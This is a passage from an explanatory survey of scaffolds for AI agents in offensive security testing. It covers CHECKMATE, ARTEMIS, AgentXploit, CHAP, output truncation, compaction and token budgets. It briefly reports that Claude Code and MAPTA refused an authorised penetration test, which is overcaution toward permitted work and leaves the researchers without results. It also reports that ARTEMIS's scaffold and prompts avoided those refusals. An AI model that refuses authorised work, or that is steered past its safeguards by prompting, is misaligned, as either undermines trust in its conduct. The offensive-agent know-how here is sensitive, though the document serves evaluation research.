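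Seah and colleagues conclude that a broader set of tools appears to improve performance, but their results give this only weak support. The intervals around the estimates were wide, so the tests may have missed a modest benefit. On Cybench, both models succeeded in only about one run in ten even with every tool, so removing tools could not lower the success rate much. The results are convincing evidence that Bash and Python can largely replace each other. The tests could not measure how much a tool helps when the agent has no easy substitute, and Seah and colleagues propose removing Python from the container, or blocking Bash from inside it, in future tests.

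### Actions above the level of a command

The argument for specialised tools starts from the mistakes models make at a command line. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, Claude Code started a standard network scan that failed for lack of permission. Adding `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, would have fixed it, but the agent switched to a more basic connection program and wrote its own scanning scripts in Python. It also tended to write web requests by hand, even though the Nuclei scanner already had thousands of ready-made checks. Wang and colleagues suspect that such tools are rare in training data. If so, installing a tool does little good unless the scaffold also brings it to the model's attention.

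*Incalmo* (2025), a system for exercises on networks of several machines, replaces the command line with an interface that lets the model state what should happen without spelling out how. The model writes short Python functions that return either a series of high-level tasks, such as "scan a network", or a series of queries about information the system already has, such as which hosts are on a public network. Separate programs, called task agents, translate each task into low-level steps. The design mostly uses ordinary code for this translation, though a language model can also do it. Other services record what the agent has found and which machines it can use, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct this from old observations.

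A plan in this form is short and has no command syntax to get wrong. It can contain only predefined tasks, but developers can add new ones.

CHECKMATE, built by Wang and colleagues, leaves the commands to a language-model agent and moves much of the planning outside it. It uses classical planning, an older branch of AI in which every action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which hold afterwards. In the practice task, "read a file" would need a known file, and its effect would be that the file's text is known. Only the folder is known at the start, so the planner would offer only "list a folder". If the listing distinguished files from folders, the planner would never offer to read `notes` as a file, as the model tried in turn 3.

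Ordinary classical planning assumes that the effects of every action are known in advance, which is rarely true in a security test, since nobody knows what a scan will find until it has run. CHECKMATE deals with this by filling in the effects afterwards. One cycle works like this:

1. The planner compares the known facts with the preconditions and lists the actions that are possible now.
2. A language model chooses one of them.
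3. A language-model agent runs it, following a template in which most of the command is already fixed. For a scan, often only the target's address is missing.
4. Fixed rules or a language model turn the output into new facts, and the planner starts again.

The template addresses syntax errors, and the list of facts addresses forgetting. The list of possible actions also helps with unfamiliar tools, because it shows the model every tool whose preconditions hold, even those that were rare in its training data.

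### Claude Code with and without a planner

CHECKMATE obtained an interactive session in 88% of its attempts on the 120 Vulhub targets. Wang and colleagues report that it improved on unmodified Claude Code's success rate by more than 20%.

Wang and colleagues then compared cost and time on 20 tasks that both systems could solve, using the same model in each. CHECKMATE averaged $0.68 and 7.75 minutes per task, 53% and 54% less than Claude Code. When they ran each task three times, CHECKMATE succeeded all three times on every task, while Claude Code did so on 75% of them. Claude Code's costs also varied far more between repeats of the same task. CHECKMATE's consistency is useful to evaluators because it makes a single run better evidence of what the agent can do.

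In one case, CHECKMATE finished in three steps and Claude Code needed 26. The two counts are not quite comparable, because a CHECKMATE step is an action that the planner chooses and an agent then carries out, possibly over several turns. Cost and time are better measures of the saving.

To see where the gain came from, Wang and colleagues gave Claude Code two simpler aids, one at a time, and ran 20 tasks three times with each version. The median cost was $1.43 for plain Claude Code, $1.11 when it was asked to keep its plan in a structured file, $0.86 when it had a searchable library of specialised tools with more than 14,000 entries, and $0.56 for CHECKMATE. Every version solved every task at least once, so the aids lowered the cost of these tasks without increasing the number solved at least once.

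The library alone accounts for about two thirds of CHECKMATE's saving, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from knowing which tools exist. This is uncertain because the test had no version with the planner but without the predefined actions. The cost figures also leave out the work of writing those actions. Each Vulhub target runs a single application with a publicly known vulnerability, and a library of ready-made modules is close to ideal for such targets. A CTF task with a new puzzle would be a harder test of the same design.

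### A supervisor and sub-agents on a live network

Most of this evidence comes from containers. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) used a working university network with about 8,000 hosts. They compared ten paid professionals, six existing agents and a new scaffold called ARTEMIS. The university gave permission and fixed the weaknesses before publication, and a researcher watched every agent run and could stop it.

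ARTEMIS adds very little to the shell itself. Its supervisor is a model with 15 tools, none of which runs a command on a target. The supervisor can start, stop and question sub-agents, keep notes and a to-do list, search its own history and the web, and submit findings. The sub-agents, modified copies of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, do the practical work through a shell. For each job, a separate module writes the sub-agent's instructions, including hints about which command-line programs might be useful. Another module checks every finding for relevance and duplication, tries to reproduce it, and sends it back if that fails.

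ARTEMIS also keeps going after the supervisor signals that it has finished. The scaffold summarises the work so far, clears the context and starts a new session. It ran for 16 hours this way, but Lin and colleagues counted only the first ten, to match the time they had asked the professionals to spend. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent, the agent from Cybench, stopped in just under two hours.

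Lin and colleagues scored each valid finding by severity and technical difficulty. The table shows the top four places and all the other agents that found anything. Professionals took the places in between.

| Place | Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
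| 4 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. It would have come third by number of valid findings, behind two people with 13 each, so its exact place depends on a scoring formula that Lin and colleagues designed for the study. The three entries with GPT-5 are more informative about scaffolds. The same model scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, but the numbers of valid findings were closer, at six, four and four. ARTEMIS scored higher mostly because it found more serious or more difficult weaknesses, and its checking module still let through five invalid or duplicate findings.

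Each of these figures comes from a single run. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were too small for statistical tests, and a gap of two findings could easily be luck.

The remaining three agents found nothing, for reasons that have little to do with security skill. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and met no refusals, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its scaffold and prompts. Incalmo stalled while exploring the network, and they blame its rigid task graph. That would illustrate the risk of a high-level interface, but the diagnosis comes from the developers of a rival system. Incalmo also accepts only a list of targets, so it never received the full instructions that most of the other agents had.

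Working through a command line hurt ARTEMIS on one system and helped it on another, and no choice of shell tools would have changed that. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness in a remote-control system with a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS struggled with the graphics and reported only minor faults. An older server used encryption so outdated that modern browsers would not load its page. The professionals gave up on it, while ARTEMIS reached it from the command line.

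Lin and colleagues also gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed. With enough help, it found each one at least once in attempts limited to two hours. They infer that ARTEMIS had trouble recognising what was worth pursuing, not carrying it out. A tool that makes commands easier to write would not have helped much with that.

ARTEMIS's advantage nearly disappeared on Cybench. With GPT-5 it solved 48.6% of tasks and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They had expected little improvement because ARTEMIS adds planning rather than security knowledge, and a single-machine CTF needs little coordination. If they are right, two scaffolds can score about the same on a benchmark of short CTFs but perform quite differently on a large network.

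### Do the gains survive equal budgets?

A scaffold with several agents, long notes and automatic restarts normally uses more computation than a single loop. Some of its advantage may come just from the extra attempts, and a single loop might do as well with the same amount of computation.

CHECKMATE passes this test easily on the tasks where Wang and colleagues measured cost, because it spent less than the agent it beat. The ARTEMIS study leaves the matter open because it compared ten hours of ARTEMIS with less than 20 minutes of Codex. Restarting Codex with a summary until ten hours had passed would have shown how much of the gain came from persistence, but Lin and colleagues did not try this.

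*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares a system that has specialised tools with Codex, a single agent that has a shell. Both used the same model and were given the same code and task. The specialised system audits the source code of AI agents for security weaknesses. Its Analyzer searches the code with tools that trace how the pieces depend on each other, and keeps its evidence in a report outside the context window. Its Exploiter reads the report and tests each suspected weakness on an isolated copy of the software. The benchmark has 72 known weaknesses from 12 open-source projects, and a separate program checks whether each attempt succeeded.

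Each version had three runs at each task, or 216 in total:

| Agent | Token cap | Mean tokens used | Mean time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, default | 40,000 | 29,500 | 62 seconds | 38.4% |
| Codex, four times the cap | 160,000 | 92,000 | 219 seconds | 45.8% |
| Codex, matched cap | 108,000 on average | 76,000 | 181 seconds | 46.3% |
| AgentXploit | varies by task | 108,000 | 455 seconds | 59.3% |

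AgentXploit led Codex by about 21 percentage points at the default cap. The lead shrank by a little over a third, to 13 points, when the caps were matched so that Codex could spend as much.

Only 29 of the 216 unsuccessful Codex runs used up the default cap. In 92 of the 216, Codex declared the job finished, usually with much of its budget left. Liang and colleagues therefore also told Codex to continue until it succeeded or ran out of tokens in the runs with higher caps. The rise from 38.4% to 46.3% reflects both this instruction and the larger budget, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

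Even so, only the caps were matched, and Codex averaged 76,000 tokens while AgentXploit averaged 108,000. Codex's lower use does not seem to have put it at a disadvantage. In the row with four times the cap, it averaged 92,000 tokens and had one fewer success. Its score had levelled off, so another 16,000 tokens, to match AgentXploit, would probably not have closed the 13-point gap.

But all of these budgets are small. The joint exercise allowed 2.5 million tokens per run, more than 20 times AgentXploit's average. It is unknown whether the lead would last at that scale.

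The cause of the remaining 13 points is also unclear. Liang and colleagues say they compared whole systems, which differ in their stopping rules, tool scheduling, context management and prompts. One of their examples suggests that record-keeping mattered. Codex opened the file that contained the weakness but moved on to an unrelated one without connecting what it had read to a risk, whereas the Analyzer wrote the connection into its report. Both agents could read the file, so access to the code doesn't explain the difference. A shell agent that kept notes in a file might recover part of the gap, much as the structured plan made Claude Code cheaper in Wang and colleagues' test.

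In all three studies, researchers tested their own systems against agents built by others. They also helped determine how success was measured. Lin and colleagues designed the scoring formula, Wang and colleagues defined the milestones and judged by hand which ones a run had reached, and Liang and colleagues assembled the benchmark. This doesn't make the results wrong, but developers spend months fixing the weak points of their own scaffold, while the rival usually gets one prompt and its default settings. This uneven effort tends to widen the gap. The joint exercise had no new scaffold to promote, and it found the smallest effect. It also tested a smaller change, since it removed tools that could substitute for each other and never tested a planner or a supervisor.

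## How much of a command's output does the model see?

A tool's output must fit into the model's context window together with the earlier turns. This is difficult with security tools because many of them print a line for each thing they examine. A scan of a web server can print a line for every address it tries. A disassembly, which turns a compiled program back into readable instructions, has one line per instruction, so even a small program can fill tens of thousands of lines. At 20 tokens per line, 10,000 lines come to 200,000 tokens, the size of the smallest context window among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested. Even on school-level tasks, Turtayev and colleagues found that about 10% of observations were too long for the model's context window.

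A long context can also make a model perform worse before it is full. *Context Relay for Long-Running Penetration-Testing Agents* (Vangeli, Brynielsson and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which performance began to decline somewhere between 10,000 and 32,000 tokens. Those studies date from 2023 to 2025, so newer models may handle longer contexts. Penetration tests are especially prone to this problem because failed attempts and fruitless scans pile up in the context alongside the few results that matter.

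Scaffolds shorten command outputs as they arrive, remove or replace old ones later, or do both. Each method hides information from the model, which can recover it more easily with some methods than with others.

### Cutting output to a fixed length

The simplest remedy is truncation, which cuts each observation to a fixed length before the model sees it. Turtayev and colleagues started with a cap of 500 characters and a history of five turns, so the model saw at most 2,500 characters of output at a time. They later gave it the full history and raised the cap to 3,500 characters, or roughly 900 tokens. Over the 30 turns of their best agent, the observations could total 105,000 characters, or about 26,000 tokens. When the number of turns is fixed, a cap on each observation also limits the total output in the history.

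The agent solved more tasks afterwards, but the researchers had also changed other settings. Their later tests, which changed one setting at a time, did not vary the output cap, so its separate effect is unknown.

A cap can hide the one line that leads to the flag. Suppose the `notes` folder in the practice task contains `server.log`, which has 5,000 lines of 70 characters each. Every line records an ordinary page request except line 2,600, which records that a backup was saved to `/task/archive/b7.txt`. That backup contains the flag. The model runs `cat notes/server.log`, which prints 350,000 characters, or nearly 90,000 tokens at four characters per token. A cap of 3,500 characters leaves room for 50 lines, 1% of the log.

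| Part kept | Lines the model sees | Output it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 50 | tables with column names, the first of many errors |
| End | 4,951 to 5,000 | final results, most Python error messages |
| Both | 1 to 25 and 4,976 to 5,000 | output of an unknown kind |

Line 2,600 is missing in all three cases. Keeping the end of the output would include it with the smallest increase in the cap, but the cap would still have to be about 168,000 characters, 48 times its current size.

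The model's next action depends partly on whether the scaffold marks truncated output. Suppose the scaffold returns only 50 harmless lines of a 5,000-line log. A notice such as "4,950 lines omitted" shows that the model has received very little of the log. Without the notice, the output contains little to indicate that there are more lines.

The log is a file, so the model can go back to it. It could print the next 50 lines in each turn, but reading the whole log this way would take 100 turns. Searching for `picoCTF` would find nothing, because line 2,600 contains the location of the flag and not the flag itself. A better search removes the ordinary lines:

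```
grep -v "GET /" notes/server.log
```

This prints every line without a page request, which in this log is only line 2,600. The model can work out what to search for from the truncated observation, since any 50 lines show what an ordinary line looks like.

Truncated output is harder to recover if it was only printed to the screen. The model then has to run the command again, which is quick for `ls` but not for an hour-long network scan. If a server sends a message only once, the truncated text can be lost permanently. Even where truncation is rare, as in the joint exercise, one missing line can determine whether a run succeeds.

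### Saving the output to a file

A scaffold can avoid permanently losing output by saving all of it to a file and giving the model an excerpt, the number of lines and the file's path. The model can also save the output itself by adding `> scan.txt` to a command, which sends the output to that file instead of the screen. The full text then stays out of the context, and the model can search the file repeatedly.

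This changes nothing for `server.log`, which was already a file. The benefit is greatest for slow scans and for programs whose output differs on every run. It is also large for a disassembly, where the model often needs only one function and can look it up by name.

Each search takes a turn, and the scaffold may truncate its result as well. The model also has to guess what to search for. If it only runs searches, it will miss any odd line they don't match, even one that a person scrolling through the log might notice.

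In theory, giving a security agent output files has little downside. Their effect on scores can only be guessed, because there seems to be no published experiment that adds them and changes nothing else.

### Having a second model summarise

EnIGMA, the agent with the debugger and server tools, instead uses summarisers to condense tool output that would otherwise exceed the context window, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026). A second model reads the long output, and the main model receives a short summary.

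Unlike a fixed cut, a summary can preserve a line from the middle of the output. If the second model reads all 5,000 lines of `server.log` and mentions the backup, the main model gets the decisive fact in its next turn. But the second model may instead report only that the log contains ordinary page requests, which is true of 99.98% of the lines. It is more likely to pick out the backup if the scaffold also gives it the main model's task. If the output doesn't fit in the second model's context window, the scaffold has to split it.

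A truncated observation is incomplete, but the lines it keeps are accurate, whereas a summary may contain a wrong path or a fact that was never in the output. A single wrong character in `b7.txt` would send the main model to a file that doesn't exist. The model needs the original text to recover from such an error, so it makes sense to save the output to a file as well. Vangeli and colleagues worry that when a system summarises throughout a run, the model making the decisions may lose access to useful raw information.

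The survey lists a best result of 13.5% for EnIGMA on the NYU CTF benchmark. That score is for the whole agent, including its interactive tools, so it can't be attributed to the summarisers alone.

### Keeping only recent turns

Even short observations add up over a long run, so some scaffolds drop old turns. Cybench's agent keeps only the last three turns and has a limit of 6,000 input tokens. The full text of `server.log` would be about 15 times that limit.

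Suppose this agent finds the backup's path in turn 5. The observation stays in its context for turns 6, 7 and 8, and is gone in turn 9. If the agent spent those turns on something else, it has to search the log again, if it still has a reason to. A scaffold like this also removes the record of failed attempts, so the agent may repeat them.

Zhang and colleagues let the agent carry facts forward in its responses, each of which has five fields: a reflection on the last observation, a plan with the current status, a thought, a log of past actions and results, and the next action. A path from a command's output can last the whole run if the agent copies it into the log, and copies it again before that response drops out of the context, but the agent has to decide what to copy before it knows what it will need.

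The researchers also tested a version that wrote only the action, without the other four fields. They gave each version three attempts at the 40 tasks and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. With only the action, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved six tasks instead of seven and GPT-4o solved five instead of seven, but GPT-4o's average score on subtasks rose from 40.1% to 44.4%. The differences are small, and the missing fields had also given the models space to reason, so the test is weak evidence about notes in particular. The researchers varied response format and tools across their four scaffolds but did not compare a memory of three turns with a longer one.

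A milder version hides old observations but keeps the commands that produced them. In turn 9, the agent would no longer see the path, but it would see that it had searched `server.log` in turn 5 and could run the same command again. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a version in which the scaffold replaces an old observation with a short stub, and the model cannot restore the text from the stub.

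### Compaction

Compaction replaces old turns with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues used Inspect's default method, in which a model writes the summary, and set it to start once the context passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window in their study. Vangeli and colleagues report that Claude Code compacts at about 95% of capacity, and that Codex replaces its whole history with a summary as it approaches the limit.

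Starting later keeps the original text available for longer and makes losses less frequent, but the model spends more of the run with a very long context.

After compaction, the model has only what the summary contains, although the files, open shells and paused programs on the machine are unchanged. Omissions do the most damage when the summary gives no sign that anything is missing. If it mentions a backup path in `server.log` but leaves out the path itself, the model can recover it in one turn. But if it says only that the log was uninteresting, the model will probably never look at the log again.

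A long run may need several compactions. In the coding-agent study, the scaffold gives a model the existing summary and the oldest events from the middle of the history, and the model writes a new summary that replaces both. If a summary omits a detail, the agent can recover it only by finding it again on the machine.

McFadyen and colleagues always combined compaction with larger budgets and repeated submissions. The CTF and cyber-range results they reused also came from runs with compaction. Their results therefore can't show how much compaction contributed, or how much a better summary would add.

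*The Complexity Trap* (2025) directly compares hiding old observations with having a language model summarise them, on software engineering tasks. It finds that hiding them is as efficient and much simpler. The paper cautions that software tasks produce long, wordy output, which favours hiding, so the result may not carry over to tasks with shorter exchanges. It also notes that both methods followed fixed rules. The first hid observations by age alone, so it could keep the text of a file that the agent had since changed. The second summarised after a set number of turns, even if the agent was in the middle of something.

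Disassemblies and scans are verbose too, so hiding old observations might work well in security tasks. But a security agent may need one exact string from 50 turns ago, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison on security tasks. Vangeli and colleagues tested one form of compaction on its own in penetration tests, but they compared it only with an agent that kept its whole history.

### A written handover to a fresh agent

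Their system, CHAP (context handoff for autonomous penetration testing), works like a change of shifts:

1. An agent works in a shell and keeps the complete history of its session.
2. The session ends when the agent runs a command called `relay`, or automatically when the context exceeds 30,000 tokens.
3. A separate agent condenses the session into a handover record.
4. A fresh agent starts with the same opening prompt and all the records so far, and continues the test.

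The record covers the agent's position in the network, the systems it has found, its successful and failed attempts, its open sessions and the leads it has not followed. Vangeli and colleagues instruct the model to keep exact commands, paths and results, and to save space by cutting explanations. In the practice task, a good record would include the path `/task/archive/b7.txt`, while an ordinary summary might mention only a backup.

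In one run, the first agent handed over at turn 61 and its successor submitted the flag at turn 98. The record included the exact contents of `flag.txt`, which the first agent had read but set aside because they weren't in the expected format. A less detailed summary might have included only that the agent had found no flag.

The test used 11 AutoPenBench tasks based on real-world vulnerabilities. The researchers had removed hints and closed unintended shortcuts. Each agent used GPT-5.1 Codex mini and had up to 220 turns per task. The comparison agent had the same model, main prompt and settings, but no handovers. Both versions attempted all 11 tasks twice.

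| Measure | Without CHAP | With CHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in each run | 3 of 11 (27.3%) | 4 of 11 (36.4%) |
| Tasks solved in at least one run | 5 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Mean turns per task | 175.9 | 177.0 |
| Mean turns per solved task | 82.2 | 101.6 |
| Mean cost per task | $1.02 | $0.69 |
| Mean cost per solved task | $0.27 | $0.37 |
| Mean cost per unsolved task | $1.31 | $0.86 |

The rise from 27.3% to 36.4% is one extra task per run, or eight successes instead of six across both runs, a difference chance could easily produce. Over the two runs, both versions solved the same four tasks, and each solved one more that the other did not. Vangeli and colleagues call their results preliminary.

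The cost saving is better supported. The paper reports a 32.4% reduction in token expenditure, based on the fall in cost from $1.02 to $0.69 per task. The number of tokens may have fallen by a different percentage, since providers often charge different prices for different kinds of token. Both versions used almost the same number of turns, so CHAP saved money by making each turn cheaper, as expected when each call carries less history. Nearly all of the saving came from tasks the agent failed.

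Solved tasks took about 20 more turns on average with CHAP. Vangeli and colleagues attribute this to information lost in the handover, after which the new agent has to reorient itself. That is plausible, but CHAP's average includes a task that the other version never solved, which would account for some of the gap if it took unusually many turns.

The automatic trigger also came very early, at 7.5% of the model's 400,000-token context window. The researchers chose this threshold to ensure that handovers happened, and it caused 38 of the 53. They acknowledge that it may have ended some sessions too soon. A model with a smaller window might benefit more from handovers, because GPT-5.1 Codex mini could often have continued with its full history.

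The experiment did not test CHAP's distinctive feature, the form of its record. That would require a third version that handed over an ordinary summary at the same points. The results do suggest that forgetting was only part of the difficulty, since both versions failed five of the 11 tasks in all four runs. This fits the penetration-testing survey's conclusion that the remaining performance gap increasingly reflects the models' reasoning.

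### A memory shared between the parts of an agent

An agent can also lose information when its context is short. Some systems divide the work between modules, such as a planner and a command writer, and a result that reaches the planner may never reach the command writer. In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) added five features, one at a time, to each of three such systems, all running on GPT-4. One feature, Global Context Memory, keeps the results of earlier steps in a shared memory or a lasting plan.

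The researchers measured the share of subtasks that each system completed on practice machines:

| System | Without the memory | With the memory | Gain in points | Largest gain from another feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttacker | 25.9% | 38.2% | 12.3 | 27.1 (adaptive planning) |
| PentestGPT | 41.2% | 54.9% | 13.7 | 16.2 (messages between modules) |
| PenHeal | 52.1% | 56.3% | 4.2 | 20.3 (adaptive planning) |

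The memory helped all three systems, but another feature always helped more. PenHeal gained least, perhaps because it already kept a persistent plan. The researchers' analysis of failures also suggests that memory is a problem. When agents missed hints or left parts of a task undone, the researchers attribute half of the failures to information buried in long prompts.

This is a clearer test than changing several things at once, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Huang and colleagues report the gains as single percentages without ranges, so it is hard to tell how much they would vary across repeated tests. They also rebuilt AutoAttacker and PenHeal from published descriptions, and their versions may be weaker than the originals. People helped the agents during the tests, which makes the results harder to compare with those of an agent that works alone.

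GPT-4 as a single chat agent, with no added memory, completed 72.7% of the subtasks. The three systems divided into modules ran on the same model, and each completed fewer even with the shared memory. Much of the gain from Global Context Memory may therefore have come from repairing a weakness that the division into modules created. An agent that runs in a single loop and still has its whole history in context would gain less from it.

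## What does a limit on turns limit?

A turn cap limits how often the scaffold calls the model, but not how much happens in each turn. The run on the practice task took five turns, but a model that began with `grep -r picoCTF .`, which searches the current folder and everything below it, would find the flag in its first turn and submit it in its second.

Evaluators can also cap tokens, time, money or submissions. Each cap leaves some resources uncounted, and agents that rely on those resources get further before they reach the limit.

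| Cap | What counts | What is free | Agents it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | calls to the model | long scripts, long reasoning, slow tools | those that pack many commands into one script |
| Tool calls | each use of a tool | reasoning, long scripts inside one call | those that plan before they act |
| Total tokens | all text in and out, at every call | slow tools | those with few turns and short observations |
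| Output tokens | text the model writes | long observations and histories | those that read a lot and write little |
| Clock time | time from start to stop | tokens | fast models with fast tools |
| Money | tokens at the provider's prices | waiting | cheap models, scaffolds that reuse stored input |
| Submissions | answers | all the work before an answer | those that check before they answer |

### Turns, time and submissions

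A turn cap restricts agents that work interactively more than agents that write scripts. Setting a breakpoint, running the program and reading a variable in a debugger take three turns, while a script that does all three takes one. A tight cap can therefore cancel some of the benefit of a persistent session.

Turn caps are also hard to apply equally to different kinds of agent. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its security agent with several others. It allowed single-agent systems up to 30 steps, but ran multi-agent systems with the default settings from their own papers. One step of a multi-agent system may involve several model calls, so the two groups did not necessarily have similar budgets.

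Inspect has a message limit as well as a turn limit. A turn normally adds at least two messages, one from the model and one from the tool. If a run starts with two messages and the model makes one tool call per turn, a limit of 30 messages allows 14 turns. Some researchers combine units. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) sets one budget for successful tool calls and another for output tokens, so failed calls don't count against the tool budget and input tokens don't count against either.

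*Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the length of a run as the time the model spends generating text plus the time its tools take. When the tools are much slower than the model, a time cap limits the number of turns to roughly the time budget divided by the time per tool call. If each scan takes an hour, like the one in AutoPenBench, an agent that runs scans one after another can complete at most ten in ten hours, however fast its model is.

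Ma and colleagues tested the effect on four text adventure games, using Qwen3 models of six sizes and adding delays of up to about 50 seconds per action. In one game with no added delay and a time budget of 50 to 120 seconds, the model with 8 billion parameters beat those with 14 and 32 billion. They attribute this to the smaller model's speed, which allowed it more turns. With the longest delay, all the models had a similar number of turns, and the largest did best in every game. A short time limit can therefore put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one when tools respond quickly.

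Clock time also includes delays unrelated to the agent, such as waiting for a busy model provider. Inspect can limit working time instead, which excludes time spent waiting for a connection and retrying failed requests. AISI advises evaluators to set a clock limit too, because working time can miss activity such as programs that keep running while the agent waits.

A cap on submissions limits guessing, which matters more for multiple-choice questions than for flags. In experiments outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run and removed multiple-choice questions from one benchmark so that agents couldn't guess the answers. They also ended a run when a separate model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent.

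### The cost of resending the history

A token cap is harder to relate to the length of a run, because in a simple loop the scaffold resends the whole history at every call. Let *p* be the length of the opening prompt, *a* the text that each turn adds to the history, and *o* the text the model writes in a turn, all in tokens. At turn *i*, the model takes in the opening prompt plus the additions from the *i* − 1 earlier turns:

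```
input at turn i = p + a(i - 1)
```

Adding this up over *n* turns, with the output of each turn, gives:

```
total = np + an(n - 1)/2 + no
```

The middle term grows with the square of the number of turns. The model's text counts as output when the model writes it, and again as part of *a* in every later call.

Suppose the opening prompt has 3,000 tokens, each turn adds 1,500 to the history, and the model writes 300 per turn.

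| Turns | Input at the last call | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 24,000 | 207,000 |
| 30 | 46,500 | 751,500 |
| 50 | 76,500 | 2,002,500 |
| 100 | 151,500 | 7,755,000 |
| 250 | 376,500 | 47,512,500 |

A 100-turn run has less than seven times as many turns as a 15-turn run but uses 37 times as many tokens. A cap of 2.5 million tokens, as in AISI's transcript study, allows 56 turns, and doubling it to 5 million allows only 79. Halving the context's growth per turn to 750 tokens, perhaps by truncating observations, allows 77 turns under the original cap.

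Long reasoning increases the token total proportionally more in short runs than in long ones. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. If the model used all of them in every turn and the scaffold then dropped them from the history, the total for 15 turns would more than double, to 447,000 tokens. The total for 100 turns would rise by only about a fifth, because the history resent at each turn already makes up most of it.

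A total-token cap therefore also favors agents that pack commands into scripts, since each extra turn resends everything so far. Later turns use more tokens, from 3,300 for the first turn in the example to 85,800 for the 56th.

### How compaction and caching change the sum

McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold compacts the history when the input passes 130,000 tokens, which happens at turn 86 in the example. If compaction returned the context to the 3,000-token opening prompt, 250 turns would use about 16.3 million tokens instead of 47.5 million. Adding a 3,000-token summary and the calls to write it would raise the total to about 17 million. Over many compactions, the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns, at about 66,000 tokens per turn.

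Resetting the context earlier makes each turn cheaper still. CHAP cuts costs this way, with handovers at 30,000 tokens, without cutting turns. Cybench's agent is an extreme case, taking in at most 6,000 input tokens per call, or 90,000 over 15 turns.

Caching lowers the price of resent text but doesn't reduce how much text is resent. Providers can store the input from one call and charge less when the next call begins with the same text. If a scaffold changes an early observation, the stored copy no longer matches from that point on, so methods that shorten the history can lose some of this discount.

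Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, a benchmark of agents that process very large batches of data, use a weighted token count to reflect these prices:

```
weighted tokens = uncached input + cached input/10 + 2 × output
```

In the 100-turn example, 151,500 input tokens are new and the other 7,573,500 are repeats. If all the repeats are cached, the weighted count is 151,500 + 757,350 + 60,000, or about 969,000. The table compares this with other ways to count the same run.

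| Method | Tokens counted |
|---|---|
| All input and output | 7,755,000 |
| Sonthalia and colleagues' weights | 968,850 |
| 10% of input plus all output, an example in Inspect's documentation | 802,500 |
| Output only | 30,000 |

A cap of 2.5 million tokens would allow 56 turns if it counted all tokens equally, 168 if it used Sonthalia and colleagues' weights, and more than 8,000 if it counted only output tokens. A description of a 2.5-million-token budget is therefore incomplete without the counting rule.

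Limits also differ in which model calls they count. Sonthalia and colleagues count any calls the agent's own programs make to the model. McFadyen and colleagues exclude the tokens used by the models that judge answers. Inspect lets a developer suspend the token limit for part of the code, and AISI gives the example of a summary that uses many tokens. If two scaffolds have the same token cap but only one counts its summaries, the other can use more tokens in total.

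A money cap takes caching into account automatically, but depends on current prices. Inspect's documentation gives example prices for one model: $2 per million input tokens, $10 for output, $2.50 for storing input in the cache and $0.10 for reading it back. At those prices the 100-turn run would cost $15.75 without caching and about $1.44 with it. A $2 cap would allow 34 turns without caching and 123 with it. If the provider later changed its prices, the same cap would allow a different number of turns, so money is a poor unit for comparing results from different years. It is a better unit for estimating what an attack or a test would cost today.

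### Does the pattern appear in real runs?

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives token totals for agents with limits of 15, 30 and 50 messages, which the paper defines as turns of interaction. The tasks are unrelated to security. Agents use a shell, Python and a text editor to predict outcomes such as which papers will be cited most. The paper reports that raising the limit often increased token use more than proportionally.

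This is true of some of the 11 models. When the limit doubled from 15 to 30 turns, the three Claude models used 2.7 to 3.2 times as many tokens. The formula gives 3.6 times as many for the example, while a fixed number of tokens per turn would give twice as many. Two Gemini 3 models roughly doubled their use. Five of the other six models increased theirs by less than half, and the sixth, GPT-5.1, used 11% fewer tokens.

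The likely reason is that many runs finished early. A run that needs 12 turns uses the same number of tokens under either limit. The formula estimates token use for a run that reaches the cap, so it overstates the average when most runs stop sooner.

McFadyen and colleagues convert turns to tokens more directly. Published results on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, use caps of 50 to 250 turns. The researchers checked how many tokens their own runs had used when they reached those caps. They averaged the totals for each model and took the median across models. The medians ranged from 473,000 to 16 million tokens, with the highest at 250 turns.

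The example with compaction gives 16.3 million for 250 turns. This is close to the measured figure, but partly by luck, since the example's values are invented. For 50 turns it gives 2 million, over four times the measured figure. The measured total rises 34-fold from 50 to 250 turns, but the formula can't produce more than about a 25-fold rise, and compaction should make the rise smaller. Later turns probably added more text than earlier ones, so a single value for *a* is too simple for these runs.

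McFadyen and colleagues applied the same method to the time limits in Terminal-Bench. These limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task, and the corresponding token totals range from about 1 million to 7.3 million. The longest limit is about 20 times the shortest, but its token total is only about seven times as large. Tasks with long limits may involve more waiting for slow programs, which uses time but no tokens.

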